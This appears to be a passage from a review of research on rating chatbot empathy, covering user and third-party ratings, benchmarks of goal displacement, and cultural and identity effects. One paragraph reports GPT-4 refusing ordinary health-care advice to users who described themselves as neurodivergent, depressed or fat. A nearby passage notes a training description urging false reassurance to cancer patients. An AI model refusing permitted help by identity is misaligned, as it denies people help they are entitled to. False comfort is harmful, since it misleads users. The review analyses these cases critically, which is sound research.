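Psychologist Mark Thornton offers a different explanation for the models' success in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), comparing it to the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average is usually closer to the truth than most individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging 100 independent guesses cuts the typical random error to a tenth. A language model learns from text by a huge number of people, so comparing its reply with one person's may be like comparing a crowd's average with a single guess. Thornton calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy" in Dartmouth's *Quoted* (2026).

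The language data partly support the analogy. In the first set of replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues coded, the most common tactics among people were also the most common among models, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but the models varied less. Averaging would produce roughly this pattern. Some people also used terms of endearment or offered prayers, but too rarely for the researchers to keep these as categories, and an average would tend to lose them.

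But replies can't be averaged like numbers, and there is no single correct reply for errors to scatter around. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, so a model may have learned to imitate popular replies more than typical ones. To test the analogy, researchers could have an editor merge several people's replies into one and see whether the merged reply scores as well as a model's. Even if it did, a reply that suits most people could be wrong for a particular seeker, such as a widow who mainly feels relieved.

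If Thornton is right, the hidden-source experiments are weak evidence that AI is better at empathy than humans, because they compare each human writer with material from many others. The explanation wouldn't make the model's reply less useful to the person who receives it.

Thornton then asks whether people should use AI for empathy and draws a second analogy, with placebos. A sugar pill can make a patient feel better without containing any medicine, and many people think a doctor shouldn't prescribe one even if it works. Thornton suggests that clear benefits may likewise not be enough to justify using empathic AI.

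A common objection to placebos is that they deceive people, but this applies only partly here. GPT-4's replies kept some of their lead when participants knew the source, so not all of the benefit depends on a false belief. Other objections are that a person might feel cared for when nobody cares, or might stop looking for someone who does. A high rating can't resolve these objections.

### Chat partners who rated the chatbot lower

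In the experiments so far, models usually got higher ratings than people. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, found the reverse when the judges had chatted with the model themselves. They analysed 155 online conversations about news articles, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between two people. Participants then rated their partner's empathy from 1 to 7. Human partners averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04.

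The chatbot was GPT-3.5 in the 19 conversations from 2023. In the 77 from 2024, it was the same version of GPT-4 that Ovsyannikova and colleagues used, so an older model isn't a good explanation. The experiments differed in other ways.

| | Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Reader of a reply to someone else | Partner in the conversation |
| Subject | A personal experience | A news article |
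| Format | One written reply | A chat, with at most two sentences per chatbot turn |
| Source | Hidden or shown | "Bot:" before the chatbot's messages |
| Main question | Was the response compassionate? | Did your partner have "genuine empathy"? |

The visible "Bot:" label probably lowered the ratings, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The reported test statistic implies that people were rated about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher. When the source is hidden, models' replies are rated about 0.54 higher than people's, and the label lowers their ratings by about 0.34 to 0.47. These figures come from different scales, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, but the two effects alone should give people and chatbots about the same ratings.

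The word "genuine" could explain some of the rest. A participant who thinks software can't feel anything has reason to give it a low score however well it writes. Answers to more specific questions fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 4, chatbots scored 0.75 points lower than people for sharing the participant's emotions, but only 0.33 points lower for seeing the participant's point of view.

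The conversations also gave the chatbot little chance to do what models do well. Nobody had come for support, and its instructions were to ask for opinions on the article, not how the other person was feeling. Two-sentence replies left little room to paraphrase, validate and advise. The chatbot was also instructed not to act like an AI, which may have seemed insincere when it was labelled "Bot".

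Some evidence suggests that the chatbots' wording was weaker too. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o (2024) rate the conversations without telling it which partners were chatbots, and it also scored the chatbots lower than the people, 4.10 against 4.98. However, its ratings hardly correlated with the participants' (0.07), and it could identify chatbots with 61% accuracy, so it may have been responding to signs of machine writing. Programs trained on EPITOME labels detected more emotional reactions (expressions of warmth) in the chatbots' messages but fewer interpretations (expressions of understanding).

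Researchers could find out which differences matter by changing them one at a time. They could remove the "Bot:" label for half of the participants, or replace the question about "genuine empathy" with one about the messages. They could also show the conversations to third-party raters. If those raters preferred the chatbot while the participants preferred people, taking part in the conversation would be part of the explanation.

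Liu and colleagues also asked the 2024 participants how good the conversation was. Chatbots scored higher than people on this question but lower on empathy, so a company comparing chatbots with its human staff would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two it asked customers about.

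## Users' ratings of empathy in their own conversations

People who bring their own problems to a chatbot know what they hoped to get from it, but a transcript may not show this. In *SENSE-7*, a study in which office workers rated their own conversations, one user gave replies lower ratings for lacking videos, though the user had never asked for any. The same user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning a kind but firm leadership style, and got an answer about adopting a child. An outside rater might have found these replies considerate.

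### The case for and against asking the recipient

Hidden wishes like these are the main reason to have recipients rate empathy themselves. Outside experts' scores can also be a poor guide to how a reply felt, since they barely matched seekers' own ratings in the comparison by Kumar and colleagues. A chatbot's opinion of itself can't replace the recipient's rating either. When Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, asked the 2022 chatbot BlenderBot3 whether it was empathetic, it answered that it was of course both empathetic and sympathetic.

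Concannon and Tomalin's review of how developers test chatbots for empathy found no widely accepted method. The developers of XiaoIce, Microsoft's companion chatbot, treated the number of messages per session and the number of active users as signs of empathy. Concannon and Tomalin object that heavy use need not indicate empathy, since people can also spend all day on a computer game. Some teams measured how closely a chatbot's wording matched a reply written by a person, although such measures agree poorly with human judgement. One team asked users only whether an exchange was good, OK or bad. Another asked raters whether the speaker "understands the feelings of others", which some raters may think no software can do.

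Concannon and Tomalin nonetheless prefer third-party raters, because several observers can score the same transcript. Only one person can rate a conversation as its recipient, and nobody can repeat the conversation to check that rating, because the chatbot may answer the same prompt differently next time.

Concannon and Tomalin adapted a scale for rating therapists into the Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication. Observers read a whole conversation and rate ten items from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extensively). For "warmth", they judge whether the system seems friendly, cordial and sincere. For "responsiveness", they judge whether it follows the user's lead or pursues its own agenda. Concannon and Tomalin added "fallacy avoidance", on which a system loses points for claiming experiences it can't have had. For example, it can tell someone with insomnia that some people find chamomile tea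 helpful, but it loses points for saying that the tea often helps it to sleep. Concannon and Tomalin published the scale before validating it, and they don't claim that a 7 on every item is ideal.

The objection to using recipients as raters is a good one if the aim is to check a single rating. Kappa measures agreement between raters, so researchers can't calculate it from one recipient, and an odd rating may reflect either an unusual need or a careless click. The objection matters less for comparing chatbots, because researchers can assign users to chatbots at random and compare average ratings over many conversations.

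### Questionnaires for recipients

Concannon and Tomalin knew of only one paper that had adapted a measure of human empathy so that users could rate a system. In its questionnaire, Putta and colleagues ask users whether the agent "comforts me when I am upset" and appreciates how their experiences feel to them. They also ask whether the agent's appearance or audio is pleasant, which makes little sense for a text chat.

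Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, developed a shorter questionnaire. Thirty experts helped to generate the items, 324 participants helped to select them, and another 396 took part in validating the result. Users rate their agreement with ten statements in two groups:

- **Emotional responsiveness** has six statements, such as "The chatbot considered my mental state" and "The chatbot sympathized with me."
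- **Understanding and trust** has four. Three say that the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is "I trusted the chatbot."

*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) provides a Chinese version of the scale. It reports cultural differences in the ratings when a system showed no empathic behaviour, rather than when it did.

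The two groups of statements can give different results. For *Watching AI Think* (2026), 234 people each told GPT-4o about a habit they wanted to improve and about a situation that had raised difficult feelings. Before the reply, some participants saw a panel of the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds. The panel stressed emotional support for some of them and expertise for others, but the same prompt produced the replies for everyone. After each reply, participants rated the chatbot on sliders from 0 to 100.

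| "Thinking" shown | Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 49.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| Expertise | 39.2 | 71.6 | 52.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 45.8 |

The emotional panel significantly raised emotional responsiveness compared with no panel, and the expertise panel significantly raised understanding and trust. Judging by the averages, the total gives the two groups of statements weights of 60% and 40%. A developer who saw only the totals of 55.6 and 52.2 would conclude that the two panels had similar effects.

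### How SENSE-7 collected its ratings

*SENSE-7* recruited employees of a large technology company and randomly assigned each to one of four chatbots for about four weeks. Two used GPT-4, one of them with a prompt that encouraged empathy. The others used Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how people rate empathy than of how empathetic current chatbots are. Of the 151 employees who had at least one conversation, 109 completed at least five conversations and a final survey. Those 109 supplied 695 conversations.

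Before each conversation, users chose a topic, described what they needed, and said whether they wanted minimal (1), moderate (2) or high (3) empathy. Afterwards they rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), for empathy overall and on seven dimensions. They could also mark empathy as not applicable. Finally, they rated the whole conversation on the same dimensions.

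| Dimension | What the chatbot should do | A user's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognise the user's feelings | It named the pressure of supporting a family |
| Cognitive understanding | Grasp the user's viewpoint and goals | It needed four rounds of feedback to produce a detailed fitness plan |
| Response appropriateness | Adapt to the user, including when to give advice | It jumped to solutions for trouble with a boss |
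| Prosocial expression | Show concern and a wish to help | It told someone heartbroken over suing their own sister that it couldn't help |
| Interest | Show curiosity and attention | It asked to see a list of priorities before summarising them |
| Contextual understanding | Consider the user's circumstances | It gave generic suggestions to someone who felt sad |
| Relational continuity | Recall earlier details | It remembered that a user had been cutting a dog's walks short |

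This definition is broad enough to include asking for a document before summarising it, which is good service but not something many psychologists would call empathy. Each dimension is described in a single sentence, so users have to interpret much of it themselves. This is partly why Agarwal and colleagues had trouble rewriting the scale as a full specification.

### When users wanted empathy

Compared with information tasks, such as writing or learning a skill, users wanted 0.68 points more empathy for personal issues and 0.41 points more for problems at work, on the three-point scale. These figures are adjusted for differences between users, such as age and attitudes to AI. The differences between topics support the case for separate definitions.

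Users marked empathy as applicable in 45.9% of the 6,997 turns. This is weak evidence that they often found empathy irrelevant, because *SENSE-7* doesn't make clear whether a "turn" can be a user's own message, which nobody rated. The conversations averaged ten turns and were meant to last five to ten minutes. The chatbot's replies averaged 1,369 characters, so ten of them would come to about 2,300 words. That is a lot to read in that time while also typing, so the count may include users' messages. If half of the turns were users' messages, empathy applied to about nine in ten replies.

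### The effect of one poor reply

When a user rated any reply "poor" or "very poor" on any dimension, their rating of the whole conversation was 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the topic, the chatbot and the user's characteristics. This difference is larger than the 0.47-point gap between the best and worst chatbots.

One poor reply may well spoil a conversation, but the study's design could exaggerate the effect. Users labelled every reply before they rated the whole conversation, so someone who had just clicked "poor" would probably still be thinking about that reply. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, averaging 11.7 turns compared with 9.5 for those without one. A longer conversation has more replies that could be poor, and people may also keep typing because the chatbot hasn't yet given them what they need.

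A company should count poor replies as well as averaging the scores. A chatbot that earns nine 5s and one 2 averages 4.7, which looks excellent, but the customer may mainly remember the poor reply.

GPT-4 with the empathy prompt got the highest ratings, 0.35 to 0.47 points above the other three. The prompt included questions for it to consider, such as "Am I accurately recognizing the user's emotions?", that closely followed the seven dimensions users later rated. This shows that a prompt written around a definition of empathy can improve ratings under that definition.

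### The same behaviour, praised and criticised

Two users had very different opinions of replies that acknowledged their feelings and then gave advice. In one conversation, the chatbot said it could understand why the user was anxious and then made suggestions. The user found it "really helpful" that the reply addressed feelings first.

The other user was worried about making progress on several projects. The chatbot listed seven suggestions, and the user replied that the list was "kind of overwhelming". The chatbot apologised in case its answer had been overwhelming, then offered three more suggestions. The user rated this reply "poor", called the empathy "superficial", and wrote that the same conversation with a person would have felt invalidating.

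The apology acknowledged the complaint, but the new list repeated what had caused it. A rater who labelled the replies by structure would put both in the same category. Most of the models' replies in the analysis by Gueorguieva and colleagues followed that structure. To see why one reply failed, a rater has to read the earlier messages and consider what the user was asking the chatbot to stop doing.

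### Topic did not predict the final rating

The overall ratings give less support to the argument about context. Conversations about personal issues scored 0.05 points higher than information tasks, and conversations about work issues scored 0.11 points higher. Ratings were 0.04 points higher for each extra point of desired empathy. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Context may matter a great deal even though it didn't affect the ratings, because users may have rated how well the empathy suited the task. Someone who wanted a quick cancellation and someone who wanted a long talk about grief could both give a 5, but by different standards. The results also fit the simpler explanation that people judge empathy in much the same way whatever the topic. *SENSE-7* did not vary how much empathy the chatbot showed within each topic, so its results can't distinguish between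 these explanations. The ratings also left little room for differences, since about 90% of the conversations averaged "good" or "very good".

In *Watching AI Think*, ratings of emotional responsiveness did differ by topic. They averaged 45.4 for conversations about feelings and 36.9 for those about habits, while ratings of understanding and trust didn't differ significantly. The wording of the questions may explain the contrast with *SENSE-7*. A suitably plain answer about bedtimes gets a low score when users rate whether a statement such as "The chatbot expressed emotions" is true, but it can get a high one when they rate quality from "very poor" to "very good". GPT-4o may also have written warmer replies about feelings. Researchers who want to compare topics need to decide whether to measure the amount of empathy or its quality.

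### Empathy or general satisfaction

Users who rated a reply highly on one dimension usually rated it highly on the others. For the 2,324 turns where all seven dimensions applied, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of ratings move together, was 0.96 out of a possible 1. The formula that converts the reliability of an average into that of a single rater also works here, with seven dimensions in place of the raters. It gives an average correlation between any two dimensions of

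$$\frac{0.961}{7-6\times 0.961}\approx 0.78$$

For the ratings of whole conversations, alpha was 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.69. Like the experts who answered the Perceived Empathy questions, users seem to have relied mostly on one general impression.

Users did distinguish between dimensions when they rated poor replies. Of the turns where all seven dimensions applied, 12.7% got at least one rating of "poor" or worse, but only 2.4% got one on every dimension. In about two-thirds of the turns with a poor rating, the same user rated another dimension "good". Separate ratings are therefore of very little use for explaining what made a good reply good, but they can help identify what went wrong with a bad one. Alpha doesn't reflect this difference because most of the replies were good.

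That general impression may have been satisfaction rather than empathy. Average empathy ratings correlated with whether the user felt the task had succeeded (0.62), whether the interaction was positive (0.66), and wanting to use the chatbot again for the same task (0.60). Empathy may help a conversation succeed, or users may rate a conversation as more empathetic because it succeeded.

Users may also count usefulness as part of empathy. One praised the chatbot for warning that its coding examples were simplified, which they took as a sign that it had considered the request from several perspectives. Another wrote that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". *SENSE-7* includes understanding the user's goals in its definition of empathy, so these are legitimate reasons to raise or lower a score. But a company can't tell from a low score whether the chatbot needs a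 kinder tone or more accurate answers. Researchers could find out by varying tone and accuracy separately, giving some users a warm reply with a mistake and others a curt reply without one. If the mistake lowers the empathy rating as much as the curtness does, the scale is mostly measuring satisfaction.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to vary only the empathy of a GPT-4o chatbot that coached people to exercise more. One version had instructions not to be empathetic, one kept the model's usual manner, and one followed a scheme based on how health professionals answer patients. Each participant used all three, a week at a time, over six weeks. Empathy ratings averaged 4.62 for the unempathetic version, 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the professional one, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Users' intention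 to follow the advice, however, improved faster with the professional version than with the unempathetic one, by about 0.01 points a day on a five-point scale.

Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary users' ratings of perceived empathy may be unreliable when used alone, because empathy can affect people who don't consciously notice it. The evidence for this is weak. They analysed only 13 of the 33 people who started, so they could easily have missed a real difference in the ratings. They also tested many outcomes, so the effect on intentions (p = .031) could be due to chance. But if the finding holds in a larger study, a company that relied on users' empathy ratings would overlook a benefit to those users.

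A high rating doesn't mean that users think the chatbot cares. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* regarded chatbots' empathy as simulated, and one said that people could know this and still find it comforting. Such users could sincerely rate a chatbot 5 for showing concern and 1 for "genuine empathy", the phrase Liu and colleagues used.

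### Predicting users' ratings automatically

Asking users to rate every reply is slow, so the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could estimate the ratings from the conversation alone. They removed 23 conversations that they couldn't anonymise, which left 672. For each one, they averaged the user's ratings over the dimensions and then over the replies. GPT-4o read the conversation and the seven definitions and gave a score from 1 to 5. After rounding, the users' ratings were very uneven:

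| Very poor | Poor | Neutral | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 48 | 290 | 314 |

GPT-4o matched the user's rating 48.7% of the time. A program that always answered "very good" would have matched it in 314 of the 672 conversations, or 46.7%. GPT-4o came within one level of the user's rating 96.0% of the time, but always answering "good" would have done so in 652 conversations, or 97.0%.

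The rank correlation, which was 0.37, is a fairer measure of GPT-4o because a program that always gives the same answer can't put conversations in order. If the scores followed a normal distribution, GPT-4o would correctly pick the higher-rated of two random conversations about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its scores tracked users' ratings to some extent, but far too weakly to replace them. *SENSE-7* overstates the result when it concludes that such a classifier can "effectively distinguish" levels of empathy.

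A better model might improve on this, but some of the missing information isn't in the transcript, such as the fact that a user wanted videos. Information about similar users may help more. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) used the same 672 conversations and gave GPT-4o a list of common complaints, along with similar conversations and their users' ratings. The correlation with users' ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.37.

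### Training a model for each group of tasks

Shayegani and colleagues also tried to build the context into the chatbot. They sorted the topics into four groups according to the empathy users had wanted, the empathy they perceived, and how satisfied they were. The groups were distressing, social and personal situations; learning skills; work issues and careers; and work assignments and writing. For each group, they followed four steps:

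1. They wrote a description of suitable empathy, based on users' ratings and comments and on their own expertise.
2. GPT-4o invented opening messages, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, continued the conversations by writing both sides.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's replies in the real and invented conversations, once to follow the description and once to be unempathetic.
4. They trained an *adapter* on the empathetic versions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed, so a developer can change the adapter to suit the task.

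They then compared the unmodified model, the model with the description in its prompt, and the model with the adapter. A scoring program rated each conversation from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Tasks | Unmodified | With prompt | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing, social and personal situations | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Learning skills | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Work issues and careers | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
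| Work assignments and writing | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The adapters scored best in every group, and they also scored best with Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. But the scoring program was trained to give higher scores to conversations that GPT-4o had rewritten to fit the descriptions, and the adapters were trained to imitate the same kind of conversation. The scores therefore show that the adapters picked up the intended style, but not that users would like it.

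The adapters also maintained the style better in long conversations, where the prompt's influence faded. In one example, a user with cancer asks how a type of immunotherapy works. The unmodified model gives only technical details, while the adapted one adds, "You're doing an amazing job by educating yourself". Patients would differ on whether they wanted this encouragement or just the facts.

Shayegani and colleagues report, as their main result, that the average gap across tasks between the empathy users wanted and the empathy they perceived fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The first figure comes from people's ratings of the four *SENSE-7* chatbots. The second comes from a program that estimated how users would rate the adapted Llama-3 and Phi-3 models; no new users took part. The program's estimates correlated at 0.43 with real users' ratings, so they account for only about 18% of the variation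 in those ratings. Because the source of the ratings and the underlying models changed along with the adapters, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement the adapters produced.

The gap is also hard to interpret because users said beforehand how *much* empathy they wanted, but rated how *good* the empathy in each reply was. If they also treated the final ratings as ratings of quality, someone who wanted minimal empathy for an email and got exactly that could answer 1 out of 3 before the conversation and 5 out of 5 after it. Subtracting one answer from the other would show a large gap even though the user was satisfied. It would be better to ask afterward whether the chatbot showed too little empathy, too much, or about the right amount.

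The descriptions don't always call for less empathy where users wanted less. People asked for much less when learning a skill than when facing a distressing situation, but the description for learning skills still calls for a "HIGH LEVEL of EMPATHY". It tells the model to be excited and to assure users that they are intelligent and hardworking. The description for distressing situations encourages the model to say that things are "not as bad as they think", though its examples include a cancer diagnosis. This would be false for some patients, but a chatbot could still score well for empathy by saying it.

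Shayegani and colleagues also didn't train one adapter on all four groups of tasks, or try the adapter for one group on another, so the experiment lacks the most important comparison for judging separate definitions. If a single adapter did just as well, the benefit would come from training on empathetic replies in general. New users would also have to judge the replies, and Shayegani and colleagues agree that further human evaluation is essential.

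## Tests in which the right amount of empathy depends on the task

If separate definitions of empathy are worth having, the best reply should depend on the use. Shayegani and colleagues couldn't check this because they never tried one group's adapter on another group's tasks. Other researchers have varied the setting, the user's goal or the user's identity, and in some of their tests a comforting reply is wrong.

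### Comfort in place of an answer

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) describes *goal displacement*, in which reassurance or vague encouragement replaces the help the user asked for. In its example, someone who has just lost their job tells a chatbot that they are scared, have two months of savings, and want to know what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear, then tells them to apply for unemployment benefits today, work out their monthly spending, and check their health insurance options. A reply that shows goal displacement tells them to take time to process the news and lean on friends and family.

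Their benchmark contains 230 scenarios, all of which they wrote themselves. Raters give each reply three scores from 0 to 3:

- **Goal fidelity** is how far the reply advances the user's stated goal.
- **Feasibility acknowledgment** is how well the reply deals with any fact that rules out the obvious answer, such as an eligibility limit.
- **Displacement severity** is how far supportive sentences have taken the place of useful ones, so a high score is bad.

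To judge displacement, raters imagine the reply without its purely supportive sentences. The reply scores 0 or 1 if a complete answer remains, 2 if the remainder is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left. The service-desk reply that offers condolences and asks for the death certificate would score 0 or 1, because the customer could still learn how to close the account from the practical sentences.

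In 35 of the scenarios, the user is distressed and mainly wants to be heard. The reply should comfort the user, and it fails if it offers unsolicited solutions instead, a failure Ariel and Laban call *reverse displacement*. In the scenarios with an obstacle, some fact conflicts with what the user hopes to do.

Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies from 18 models without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the percentage of replies from nine of the models that failed, meaning their average severity was at least 2. All of the strongest models now have successors.

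| Model | Obstacle, calm user | Obstacle, distressed user | Distressed user who wants comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron | 3.1 | 7.7 | 37.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5 | 53.8 | 34.3 |

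DeepSeek-V3 never let comfort replace practical help, but it offered unwanted solutions to 8 of the 35 people who wanted comfort. Making it warmer might fix this but lead it to offer comfort in place of practical help. GPT-4o-mini failed much more often with calm users than with distressed ones, so soothing people can't be the main cause of its failures. It seems to have encouraged people in plans that couldn't work.

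Two outside raters scored 191 of the replies and agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.79 for displacement and 0.89 for each of the other scores. The communication experts who scored general empathy questions for Kumar and colleagues reached a median of 0.58. Knowing what the user wanted probably made the outside raters' judgement easier, though the replies may also have differed more in quality. LLM judges agreed less well with the outside raters, at 0.49 for displacement.

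The failure rates don't measure how often real users get such replies. Ariel and Laban decided what each imaginary user wanted, and they redesigned any scenario that didn't produce displacement in at least one leading model. A real person who asks what to do first may also want more comfort than the scoring allows. A good displacement score doesn't mean that the advice was correct.

### Patient questions that need no sympathy

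Researchers can also test for context by judging whether a message calls for empathy before anyone writes a reply. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, had two annotators in Pakistan, neither with medical training, read 1,296 questions that patients had sent to online health services. The annotators marked whether the doctor's reply should express warmth or concern, and whether it should show an understanding of the patient's feelings or circumstances. These are two of EPITOME's three scales, applied to the question instead of the reply.

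The test set contained only questions on which the annotators agreed. About 48% of these needed no expression of warmth, and 47% needed no sign of understanding. By the annotators' standard, a plain factual answer was right for these patients, though it would score 0 on EPITOME.

The annotators often disagreed about the rest. Kappa was 0.52 for warmth and 0.40 for understanding. When a patient asked about pain and the menstrual cycle, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty and the male annotator saw a request for a diagnosis. The patients never said what they had wanted, so nobody knows which annotator was right.

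Judging whether a question needs warmth also takes medical knowledge. GPT-4o marked 100 questions as needing warmth because of serious symptoms when both annotators had marked them as not needing it. One of the researchers reviewed 25 of these and agreed with GPT-4o on 40%, including one about a patient with complications after a liver transplant. In another 44%, GPT-4o had overestimated the seriousness of vivid but minor symptoms, such as a numb lip after dental work. A hospital could therefore overlook serious symptoms if it wrote its definition without clinicians, or treat minor ones as serious if it relied on GPT-4o.

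### When a neutral reply may be better

Sympathy can also mislead people about who or what is talking to them. In *Who Cares?*, a workshop paper at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Branch and Covaci (2026) compare warm and neutral replies in three invented situations. They prompted GPT-5.2 either to use a warm, relational tone or to use no emotional language.

In one situation, someone whose application has been rejected asks what happened and what to do next. The warm reply begins "I'm sorry you're dealing with that", while the neutral one asks for the notice and promises to find the reason, the deadline and the options for appeal. Branch and Covaci object that the apology makes the chatbot sound like the applicant's ally, though it belongs to the institution that rejected them. By the same reasoning, a phone company can say it is sorry about a customer's father, but "I'm sorry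 you're having to deal with this fee" would be odd from the company that charges it.

Another user says the assistant sounds like their daughter and asks it to come and sit with them. Both replies explain that it can't, but the warm one also offers to stay while the user calls someone. A person with dementia might remember the offer but forget that the assistant can't come, so Branch and Covaci think the neutral reply may be safer. They don't prefer either style for a user who hasn't slept in days and has suicidal thoughts. Warmth might keep that person talking, but "I can stay with you" promises more than a chatbot can deliver. They suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by clear steps towards human help.

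These are arguments about what users might infer, but Branch and Covaci didn't show the replies to any users. Researchers could test these arguments by asking people with mild cognitive impairment to read one of the two replies and then say who had been talking to them.

### The same words in a different context

*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests models that accept speech as well as text. Its 1,885 English test items combine recordings of people speaking with short written contexts, which GPT wrote and human annotators checked. Some items keep the recording and change the context, so a person who says "Then just give him some money" might be discussing a struggling relative in one item and a political candidate in another. Others keep the words and the context but change the speaker's tone, for example from amused to angry.

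An LLM judge scored, from 1 to 6, how much each model tailored its replies to the change. When the context changed, the nine models averaged between 3.8 and 5.2. When only the tone changed, eight of them scored between 2.2 and 3.1, so they mostly gave similar answers to an angry speaker and an amused one.

The exception was Qwen-Audio, an older model, which scored 4.6 for changes of tone and had the highest score overall. But it averaged only 2.4 out of 4 for sounding natural, because it tended to analyse the recording instead of answering the speaker. A model can therefore vary its replies widely without any of them being suitable. To test suitability, raters could match each of the two replies to its context, then say whether swapping them would make the conversation worse.

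### Changing who is asking

Some differences between users should not change the reply. In *The Illusion of Empathy? Notes on Displays of Emotion in Human-Computer Interaction* (2024), Cuadra, Wang and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same messages under 65 different self-described identities. One message asked for advice on getting health care and mentioned fear of being treated differently. GPT-4 gave a "neurotypical" user six practical steps in 222 words. It told users who called themselves neurodivergent, depressed or fat that it couldn't help and that they should talk to a professional or someone they trusted.

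GPT-3.5 hardly varied its sympathy. It complimented a homophobic user with low self-esteem as warmly as a gay one. When the researchers told it to be empathetic, it comforted a self-described Nazi and did not criticise the ideology, which it had condemned without that instruction.

The refusals are plainly a fault, since neurodivergent people need health care as much as anyone. Whether the homophobic user should get less comfort is a moral question that no empathy score can settle. Both models are now outdated, and the researchers ran each message only once per model with the empathy instruction and once without it, so the examples show which failures were possible in 2024 but not how common they were.

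Replies may also differ by the patient's ethnicity. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), human raters found GPT's explanations of medical diagnoses less affectively empathetic when the patient was an African woman rather than a European woman (p = 0.029). Judging from the reported statistics, this comparison used only about 20 scores, so it needs repeating.

### Other languages and cultures

There is still little measured evidence about culture. *SPLIT* (2026) had human raters and a panel of LLM judges score models' replies in English and Ukrainian. The panel's scores agreed weakly with the humans' on empathy and showed no significant agreement on whether replies suited the cultural context. A company that relied on LLM judges to adapt its chatbot for Ukraine might therefore get little useful guidance on cultural fit.

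*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) gave six leading models a survey about emotions that concern relationships with others, which researchers had already given to people in different cultures. The models failed to reproduce the broad differences between cultures. This is a reason to doubt that a model will adjust its emotional tone correctly when it learns where a user lives, though answering a survey isn't the same as replying to someone in distress.

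Attitudes to using language models for emotional support also vary by country. The seven-country survey *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) found more positive views in the UK and the US than in mainland Europe, with the least positive in the Netherlands. If these attitudes affect empathy ratings, Dutch raters could score the same reply lower than British raters would, even if it suits users in both countries equally well.

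Randhawa and colleagues suspect that Western training data explain why GPT-4o labelled some questions as needing empathy when their two Pakistani annotators didn't. That is possible, but two annotators are too few to represent a culture, and no Western annotators labelled the same questions.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Even when a user clearly wants support, a reply can offer different kinds. Suppose a grieving man writes that his sister skipped their father's funeral because she never cared about him. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) would distinguish three things a reply could do. It could *soothe* him by comforting him and treating his feelings as understandable, *reframe* the situation by offering another way to see it, or *endorse* his view by agreeing with his explanation or his moral judgement.

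In one test, GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts, some from people venting and some from people who wanted advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. LLM judges scored the replies. Both roles made the model more soothing. As a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than it did by default, while as a therapist it did the opposite. People who vented got more soothing and endorsement than people who asked for advice.

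Two annotators from a professional counselling programme scored 60 of the replies. In a separate study, 94 American adults scored replies from the same pool, with about three people scoring each reply. The example sentences below are invented for the funeral case.

| | Example | Kappa between experts | Reliability of one lay rater | Cases lay raters noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | "It must have hurt to look for her and not see her." | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
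| Reframe | "Some people stay away because they can't face it." | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorse | "You're right, she never cared about him." | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The last column gives the share of cases marked by both experts that a majority of lay raters also marked. For endorsement, that share was 18 out of 30.

The lay raters rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that user preferences can miss a reply's effect on resentment, since a reply can strengthen someone's resentment without seeming any less helpful. This is a good reason not to rely on helpfulness ratings alone. But the raters read replies to other people, so the study doesn't show what the people who wrote the posts would have preferred or noticed.

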